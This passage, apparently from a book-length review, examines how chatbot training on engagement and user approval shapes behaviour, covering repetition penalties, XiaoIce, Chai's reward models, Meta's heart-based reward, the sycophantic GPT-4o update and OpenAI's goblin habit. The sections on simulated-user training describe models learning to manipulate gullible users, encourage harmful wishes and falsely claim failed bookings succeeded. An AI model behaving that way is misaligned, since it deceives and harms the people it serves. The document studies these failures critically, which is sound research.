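Roller and colleagues warned that a near tie with human conversations didn't mean they had nearly solved the problem. In 100 conversations with crowdworkers, BlenderBot used "Do you have" 110 times, whereas people used it 6 times in the same number of messages. BlenderBot used "have any hobbies" 34 times, and people never used it. A ban on repetition within a conversation can't prevent this, because the bot can ask every new user about their hobbies without repeating itself in any one conversation. Judges who read one short conversation at a time wouldn't notice the repetition.

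The researchers also tried to reduce overused phrases through unlikelihood training, which adds a cost for each word that would continue such a phrase:

cost = −log(1 − *p*(word))

The penalty is close to zero for an improbable word and rises steeply as the word's probability approaches 1. Training with it cut the bot's uses of "Do you have" from 110 to 60. Evaluators found this bot more engaging than Meena in 64 per cent of comparisons, down from 75 per cent for the ordinary model, but more human in 70 per cent, up from 65. Roller and colleagues think longer or repeated conversations would have shown more benefit, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

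BlenderBot could also repeat ideas in new words. If a user had a dog, the bot often claimed to have one too and to love walking it. Elsewhere, it asked what pets a user had after the user had mentioned a dog. It sometimes contradicted itself, invented facts or changed the subject to avoid going deeper. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), an outside analysis of BlenderBot 2.0, lists echoing the user, forgetting earlier turns and giving incorrect information among the original BlenderBot's limitations.

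### Needed and needless repetition

A ban on repeated words causes trouble when the user has ignored a question or asks to hear something again. *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this in a bot that asked crowdworkers to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The bot had a definite goal, unlike an open-domain chatbot, but its repetition problem was much the same.

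Their detector first measures how many words a candidate shares with each earlier sentence:

overlap = number of different words in both sentences / number of different words in either sentence

Take the invented pair "Do you want to donate today?" and "Would you like to donate today?" They share four words and contain eight different words between them, so the overlap is 0.5. That is the threshold at which the detector treats a candidate as a possible repeat. It then applies a different test to questions and statements:

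| Candidate | Needed if | Needless if |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user hasn't answered it | The user has answered it |
| Statement | The user has just asked for the information | The user hasn't asked for it |

In the published example, a user asks how to donate and the bot explains that "The donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." When the user later writes "Can you remind me again how to donate?", the bot repeats its answer exactly, and the detector allows it.

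The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the user has already said. The system tracked only five facts, such as whether the user had children or wanted to donate, and the models that identified each message's purpose often made mistakes. Shi and colleagues didn't compare their detector with a blanket ban, so the experiment doesn't show how much the distinction helped.

The detector filtered finished replies and also formed part of the reward for reinforcement learning. Fifty people talked to each version and rated it from 1 to 5 for avoiding repetition. The original bot scored 3.17, and the filter alone raised the score only to 3.25. Adding a model that imitated a human expert's choice of replies raised it to 3.78. Adding reinforcement learning to both lowered it to 3.50, and average donations fell from $0.62 to $0.53, although differences of this size could be chance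 with so few users.

An earlier reward, meant to encourage persuasive replies, failed more clearly. It favoured replies that the imitation model would have selected, but that model tended to select common sentences, so the policy learned to produce them all the time.

Whether a bot needs to repeat a question can also depend on whose goal the question serves. In one conversation, a user said they would donate nothing if they had to decide immediately. The bot later asked how much they would like to give, and they gave 50 cents. Repeating the question got the charity a donation, although the user had already answered it.

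### Repetition settings in current models

Software for running language models still offers penalties much like these, usually as settings that a developer can change. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, and a higher score means a higher probability. A repetition penalty *r* changes the score *z* of any token that has already appeared:

new score = *z* / *r* if *z* is positive, or *z* × *r* if *z* is negative

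*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 1.3 as the usual range for *r*. With *r* = 1.2, a score of 6 falls to 5, which makes the token about 2.7 times less likely relative to a new one. A score of 12 falls to 10, which makes it about 7.4 times less likely, so the penalty is larger for tokens with higher positive scores. Negative scores need the separate rule because dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5, which would make a repeat more likely. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) prints a version of the formula that divides every score, so it has this flaw.

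OpenAI's programming interfaces use two subtractions instead:

new score = *z* − α × (number of earlier uses) − β

The presence penalty β applies once to any token that has already appeared, while the frequency penalty α grows with every use. With α = 0.3, the frequency penalty lowers the logit of a full stop that has appeared 40 times by 12, which cuts its probability relative to an unused token by a factor of about 160,000.

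*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent chat models rarely need penalties against repetition because better training has largely solved the problem. Open models that write out long chains of reasoning still get stuck in loops, especially at low temperature, which makes word choice less random. In tests on difficult science and mathematics questions, the frequency penalty failed badly even at low values. Long answers use common tokens so often that the penalty effectively bans them, and the model may then repeat one token until the penalty on it grows too large and move on to repeating another. The repetition penalty worked better but still left loops in up to about 4 per cent of answers at low temperature. At high settings, it can prevent the model from using spaces and full stops.

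The researchers' alternative penalises longer repeated sequences more heavily and gradually discounts old ones. It almost eliminated loops without lowering test scores. But they expect it to work poorly when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times.

Correcting grammar also requires repetition, since most of the original text should stay as it is. In *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch and Graliński (2026) tested a repetition penalty that also counts words in the user's text. Values above 1 made models change more of the text, so they corrected more errors but made more unnecessary edits. With a penalty of 1.05, one model corrected 8 percentage points more of the verb errors, but the share of its verb corrections that were right fell by 11 points.

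The best setting was below 1, which rewards repetition, in all 27 combinations of model, set-up and language in the main comparison. The measure favours caution because it gives extra weight to avoiding wrong corrections, and grammar correction is an extreme case. But an assistant that edits a letter or quotes a contract also needs to repeat text. *Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) reports that penalising repeated sequences also often reduced accuracy in models that answer questions about images, probably because the models had to substitute worse words.

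Penalties used in training have had mixed results. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) found that a model trained with an unlikelihood penalty avoided it by switching to rare words, which improved measured repetition but fragmented the text. In *AdaThink-Med* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to adjust the length of its reasoning on medical questions. With a repetition penalty, the model answered 55.59 per cent correctly. Without the penalty, it filled its answers with repeated phrases up to the maximum length, and accuracy fell to 13.26 per cent. Models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family didn't collapse in this way when given the same training without the penalty.

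## Chai's replacement of written rules with predicted user behaviour

A written rule against repetition or very short replies rests on a developer's guess about what keeps people talking. Companies with millions of users can check that guess against their logs, which record which replies people answered. Microsoft used such records partly to guide XiaoIce, and in 2023 Chai Research went further by training a model to predict users' behaviour and using its predictions to choose replies.

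### XiaoIce and turns per session

Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, judged the success of social chatbots by the average number of conversation turns per session. They wanted XiaoIce to form an emotional connection with its users, and they thought the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person, was a poor measure of that. They expected conversations to last one turn with a search engine, one to three with a personal assistant, three to seven with a task bot and ten or more with a social chatbot.

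An example from Shum and colleagues shows how this measure can conflict with helpfulness. A user asks XiaoIce for the time. The bot has the answer but first replies with something related, then gives the time and asks whether the user is planning a trip. Shum and colleagues present this as a good combination of intelligence and social skill. It adds turns, but it also delays the answer for a user who only wanted the time.

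To keep a bot from scoring well by padding its conversations, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, averaged turns over millions of users and typically one to six months. They argue that this rules out many ways of gaming the measure. A reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" might add a turn at first, but few people would keep using a bot that talked like that.

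This argument has a gap, because people who leave for good have no more sessions and so drop out of the average. Their departure lowers the number of active users but not necessarily turns per session, which could even rise if the people who leave had short sessions. Microsoft also tracked active users, and the two measures didn't always move together. When it tested an emotion-recognition module on the social network Weibo, turns per session didn't change significantly, while active users grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, though growth over time can have other causes. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that information systems usually treat turns per session as a short-term signal and sessions per user as a long-term one.

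XiaoIce also chose its replies partly to make conversations longer. Replies in its training data were labelled 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if likely to keep it going and 2 if likely to drive it forward. For the message "I have a pain in my stomach", a reply asking whether the user had been drinking hot water was labelled 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" was labelled 2.

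Another XiaoIce component changed the subject when users' messages became bland, such as "OK" or "go on", and added 0.5 turns per session in a month-long test. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who said "Okay, I am going to bed" and whom XiaoIce then drew into a discussion of a song. This was an early, milder version of the way companion apps delay a user's goodbye. Microsoft also used users' behaviour to label comments on pictures, rating each comment by how often people had replied to it. Chai later did something similar with whole conversations.

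XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, compared with 9 for conversations between people in Microsoft's own study. Its longest session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. Shum and colleagues cite such sessions as a sign of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues, who included Shum, list the same session but add that they introduced a 30-minute limit to protect users' health, and they warn that people might become addicted.

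### Labels taken from what users did

Chai's app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Chai Research says in a blog post that it didn't pay people to rate replies because this would be expensive and because it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate. Instead, it looked in its logs for signs that a reply had been bad. Of about 70 million replies a day, users asked for another version of roughly 20 per cent, edited 3 per cent and rated 1 per cent, or about 700,000.

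*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* turns three user behaviours into labels. A reply gets a 1 on the continuation label if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it, a 1 on the retry label if the user didn't ask for another version, and a 1 on the rating label if the user gave it at least a chosen number of stars out of four.

In a conversation with *N* replies, the continuation rule gives

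label of reply *i* = 1 if *i* ≤ *N* − *K*, and 0 otherwise

(The formula printed in the paper puts reply *N* − *K* + 1 in both groups, so this version follows the explanation in words.) Take an invented conversation with a fictional detective, in which the bot gives five replies:

| Bot's reply | What the user did next | Continues, *K* = 1 | Continues, *K* = 2 | No retry | Both, with *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
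| 1. Asks what the case is | Described a stolen necklace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Accuses the user | Asked for another version, then went on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Finds a clue in the garden | Asked what it meant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Solves the case | Wrote "Brilliant! Goodnight" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Says goodnight | Closed the app | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With *K* = 2, the solution to the mystery counts as a failure even though the user called it brilliant, while the accusation, which the user rejected, counts as a success. The continuation rule treats satisfied and bored endings the same way, giving every conversation of at least *K* replies exactly *K* zeros, regardless of quality. A model trained on such labels could easily learn that conclusions and goodbyes are bad replies and that replies that leave things unresolved are good. The retry labels for these two replies are the opposite, and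 in this example both are correct.

### The reward model and the best of four replies

Chai trained a reward model to estimate from the recent conversation the probability that a reply would get a 1. In most tests, the reward model was a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

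Chai used the reward model to re-rank finished replies, as in the 2015 method. For each message, the chatbot sampled several candidates, normally four, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Choosing from a few samples can still change a bot's habits a good deal, even without a written rule. Suppose 30 per cent of the chatbot's candidate replies contain a question, and the reward model has learned to prefer questions every time. The chance that at least one of four candidates contains a question is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, so the bot asks a question in about three quarters of its replies. With 16 candidates, the figure is 99.7 per cent. The paper does not analyse the replies Chai's model chose, so it is unknown whether the model preferred questions.

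The method limits how strange the replies can become. The app can send only a reply that is among the *N* candidates, so choosing the best of four can make any given reply at most four times as likely as before. Nonsense therefore stays rare, much as it does under a KL penalty.

Compared with four candidates, eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9 per cent and sixteen by 13.6 per cent. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length. But generating more candidates costs more and can take longer. When Chai deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter, so length depends partly on factors other than what the bot wrote.

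### Longer conversations and returning users

Most of Chai's tests lasted about twelve hours and compared only conversation length. In the most informative test, the researchers randomly assigned new users to four groups and followed them for 30 days. One group talked to the chatbot without a reward model. The other three had reward models that predicted continuation, no retry, or both. Retention here means the share of users still using the app on day 30.

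| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retry rate | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 30-day retention were 10 per cent without a reward model, the three gains would raise it to about 11.2, 12.5 and 13.0 per cent.

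Of the three reward models, the one that predicted continuation produced the largest gain in conversation length and the smallest gain in retention. The one that predicted no retry lengthened conversations by less than a sixth as much but brought back twice as many additional users. If longer conversations made people return, the models should have ranked the same on both measures, so length and retention are different proxies.

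Chai's usual procedure carried this risk. It tested a reward model for retention only if the model had beaten the previous best on conversation length, because retention takes a month to measure and length takes half a day. A model that gained 3.6 per cent would normally not have been tested for retention.

The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points. The gap between 12.1 and 24.7 per cent is probably real, but the combined model's lead over the retry model could be chance. The combined model's clearer advantage is that it also kept most of the gain in length.

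It is less clear why the retry label improved retention so much. One plausible explanation is that asking for another version is a judgement on the reply itself, while people may answer a reply just because it ends with a question. But the model trained on retries didn't reduce retries any more than the other two models did, so fewer rejected replies can't explain its advantage over the continuation model. It may have improved replies in ways the retry rate doesn't measure.

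Star ratings, the only label for which users gave an explicit opinion, were a weaker guide. A reward model that predicted a rating of at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2 per cent, which could be chance. About 84 per cent of ratings were four stars, so they did little to distinguish unusually good replies. The paper suggests that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones.

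Chai's average conversation lengths also exclude conversations of more than 100 messages, because a handful of extremely long ones could distort the average. Half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, but about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. With the longest conversations excluded, the figures can't show whether the reward model made them more common or even longer.

### Does continued use reveal value?

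Chai's researchers have a serious argument for training on user behaviour. An entertainment chatbot has no task to complete, so its purpose is to be enjoyed, and people who enjoy a conversation tend to stay longer and come back. Recording what real users do also costs less than hiring raters, who have to guess what someone else would find entertaining. On this view, it is presumptuous for a developer to override users' choices in favour of some other idea of quality.

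The argument is stronger for Chai's users than for the crowdworkers in most earlier experiments, because Chai's users chose the app and could leave at any time. It is also stronger for retention than for conversation length. Someone who feels cheated by a conversation that dragged on can stay away the next day, and that absence will show up in a 30-day test.

The study uses behaviour as a measure of value. It assumes, but doesn't test, that people continue only the conversations they value. People do stay in conversations they enjoy, but they also stay out of habit or loneliness, or because they hope the next reply will be better. In the MIT experiments, the bot with the longest chats had the lowest ratings. Measuring retention doesn't remove the problem, because habit and loneliness also bring people back.

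Chai would have had to question users to test the claim. It measured conversation length, retries, stars and retention, but not wellbeing, the accuracy of what the bots said, or whether people later regretted the time they spent. Although the paper defines the share of high star ratings as a measure of engagement, it doesn't report how any reward model affected that share. The tests are good evidence that the method increases engagement, but they don't show that it increases engagingness, and they didn't measure helpfulness.

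The paper is also visibly unfinished. One passage contains the note "can add a line here", another limits the data to "X M samples", and a third gives an improvement of "X%". The abstract claims gains in conversation length of up to 70 per cent, but the highest figure in the text and tables is 54 per cent. Most of its authors worked for Chai, which earns money when people keep using its app. This doesn't make the randomised comparison wrong. The company released its models and training data, but outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to Chai's users.

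### Later work at Chai and Meta

Chai kept using a reward model but trained it to predict user behaviour instead of applying written rules. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) picked one of three small models at random to write each reply, and used the 2023 method to choose among that model's candidates. The mixture had higher engagement and retention than any of its three components or GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI. Lu and colleagues credit the variety of combining models with different strengths. This would fit the earlier evidence that people tire of a bot's repeated habits, although the experiment didn't test that explanation separately. Lu and colleagues report the size of each group as at least 10,000 users in the text but 5,000 in a caption.

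In its blog post on the 2023 work, Chai called retention its "north star metric" and conversation length an approximation that was easier to measure. Lu and colleagues warn that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", but they replace it as their main objective with the average time users spend on the app. They also conclude from higher retention that users found the mixture more useful, though they didn't measure usefulness. On its *Applied Research* page, Chai says that its monetisation and engagement increase only when it makes its AI better. That may be true of its business, but it comes close to defining better AI as AI that people use more.

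Meta has since tried similar predictions on a larger scale but used them more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including whether a user would write again within ten minutes, but took their main reward from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

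Nie and colleagues chose not to use predicted user behaviour as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because it was too easy to exploit. For example, users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups favoured long answers over useful questions. The team used predicted continuation and thumbs-ups only to help select training examples.

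Even a reward model trained on annotators' choices could be misleading. It scored version 12 of Meta's model above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations, the highest win rate of any version. Yet in the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent, and the share of days on which people used the characters hardly changed. Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning that the model has learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of pleasing users.

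## Rewards for user approval and style in large language models

Chai's most useful labels came from what users did after a reply. Developers of general assistants such as ChatGPT also collect what users say they like, through thumbs-up buttons and emoji reactions. These signals are closer to engagingness than to engagement, because people give them on purpose. But people can like a reply that is false or bad for them, and a capable model can learn to produce such replies.

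### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to get good ratings from simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round, the model held a batch of conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more probable and replies like those in the second less probable, and the updated model held the next batch. This method would suit a real product because it needs only replies marked good or bad, not two competing replies to the same message.

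| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the wish and leave out the costs |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after the user tried it | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user would try it |
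| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls this "a temporary loan" and advises keeping an eye on the inventory so nobody notices. The original model had safety training and behaved well in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

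In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. The researchers therefore mixed in users who rated such replies poorly. Even when only 2 per cent of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could get good ratings from them, the model learned to use those tactics on them and behave normally with everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. Giving it to everyone would cut the average rating by 5.8 points, while giving it only to the 2 per cent of users who are gameable would raise the average by 0.08. The harmful reply raises the expected rating whenever a user is more than 60 per cent likely to be gameable. A cue that is 100 times as common among gameable users raises that probability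 from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

In the main experiment, the cue was a profile that described some users as gullible and others as independent. The cue could also be arbitrary. When half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to target people who liked red. When nothing in the opening distinguished the two groups, the model had to infer the difference from the conversation and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies to 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others.

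### Safeguards that helped and backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-style chat, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

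Filtering was more effective. Before training, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the bad behaviour, although none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter, like a ban on stock phrases, missed variants of what it was meant to stop.

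Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and the advice setting was designed so that the risky choice tended to turn out well for the user. The simulated users are a bigger limitation, because a model that learns to please another copy of itself may be exploiting that copy's quirks. No real person rated any of the replies. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not estimate how often it would do so in a real product.

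The researchers also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions involved companies known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This is weak evidence, since lonely or distressed people may be especially likely to use companion apps.

### Deception in front of an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for approval increases deception when no individual user is being targeted. Two small open models wrote product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows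 results for the second method:

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

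Nine of the ten figures rose, but most of the increases are small. The abstract reports them as relative changes, which makes them sound much larger. Its 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the abstract leaves out Llama's fall on the same task. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

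In the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation increased even though its trained pitches beat the original model's only 50.5 per cent of the time, which weakens the idea that deception comes in exchange for success. Real people preferred Llama's trained pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, so that gain in approval wasn't just an artefact of the simulation, although the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

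### Heart reactions from real users

Meta has tested a reward for user approval on users of its Meta AI assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, as about one in a thousand did. They used this prediction, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter model, and compared versions of the model in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

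| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. The paper's introduction describes the 28 per cent gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 16 per cent. The gain was from about 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand replies.

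People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The model learned to say goodbye more often, as if the goodbye had caused the heart. In one example, the assistant answers a user's greeting by saying that it was nice chatting.

Both trained versions also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" Chai's continuation label, by contrast, marked every goodbye as a failure. A model rewarded for approval can therefore learn to close conversations that a reward for time spent would teach it to prolong. This complicates the later dispute over the source of ChatGPT's teasers (closing lines that hint at information but withhold it), because training on what users like doesn't necessarily produce them.

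Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in the second week. But this was a correlation, and they don't report whether training for hearts changed retention or conversation length.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained about its flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

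In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

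A reward can lose influence in this way even if nobody alters it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an honest correction 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the approval reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main reward has a weight of 1 − *w*, the correction scores higher when *w* is below one third, and the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is above it. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training favours. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

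The A/B tests couldn't detect the problem because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. They recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. The 2016 experiment was similarly circular because it measured success by the phrases the model had been trained to avoid. OpenAI's other evaluations also gave good results, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy.

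Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (*The New York Times*) that users in the tests preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is sensible, but counting returning users wouldn't have exposed this fault.

OpenAI says that expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone considered the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because the test results were good. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B test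 results are good.

The episode is better evidence about real users than either simulation, but it isn't a controlled test of the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI released several changes together and has published no comparison with a version without the reward. It calls its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored was also sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths, but such cases can't show how much any one reward contributed.

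### How much agreement comes from approval

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a learned reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They use the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, the same formula that gave the question rates in the worked example for the MIT experiments. Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(reward / *c*), where *c* is the weight on the penalty, is higher for the starting model's agreeing replies than for its corrections. When training is weak (large *c*), this is nearly the same as comparing the average rewards. When training is strong (small *c*), a few very high-scoring replies can decide the result.

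Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time. Every reply that corrects the claim earns a reward of 1. Ninety per cent of the agreeing replies earn 0.5, and the other 10 per cent are so charming that they earn 4.

| | Average reward | Average of exp(reward / *c*), *c* = 10 | Average of exp(reward / *c*), *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 1.00 | 1.105 | 2.72 |
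| Agreeing replies | 0.85 | 1.095 | 6.94 |
| **Share that agree after training** | | **19.9%** | **39%** |

Weak training slightly reduces sycophancy here, while strong training almost doubles it, so a developer who tried the reward only at low strength could be falsely reassured. Choosing the best of several replies, which is how Chai used its reward model, gives the same kind of result. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. This is again a hand-designed correction, but it requires detecting agreement with a false belief, which is much harder than counting question marks.

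The mathematics does not settle whether people prefer agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets in which people chose between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But for moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The preference seems to depend heavily on who gives the ratings and what they think they are rating.

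Preference training may also be blamed too much for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from example answers. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that approval isn't the only source of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because none of these models was rewarded for thumbs-up ratings from users of a live product, and the complaint about GPT-4o was that it had become worse than the previous version.

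Rewarding a pleasant style can also make a model agree more, even when no users give feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy or supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

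### A playful personality and its goblins

OpenAI has traced one harmless side effect of rewarding a style. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded replies that fitted this personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins.

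After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. By GPT-5.4, the habit was obvious. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. To find the cause, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creature words higher.

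OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. According to OpenAI, the habit could then reinforce itself. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often in the replies it generated during training. Some of those replies became example answers for later training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A KL penalty would then offer little protection, because a model that has learned from such examples already has the habit when reinforcement learning begins.

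OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

The MIT group's bonus explicitly rewarded questions, so anyone reading a transcript could see what had gone wrong. OpenAI had not intended to reward mentions of goblins, and a single mention in a reply looked harmless, just as one BlenderBot conversation did not show that the bot asked everyone about their hobbies. The consequences also lasted longer for OpenAI. The MIT researchers could drop the question bonus and train another bot from the same starting model, whereas OpenAI also had to clean the training data for later models.

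OpenAI gives no overall rate of goblin mentions and doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, so the evidence for the spread is strong but indirect. It also doesn't report that the goblin mentions made people use ChatGPT more or like it better. They were a by-product of a reward for style, and people noticed them because "goblin" is an unusual word. A habit made of ordinary words, such as an extra question at the end of each reply, could spread the same way and be much harder to trace.

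## Companion apps that delay the user's goodbye

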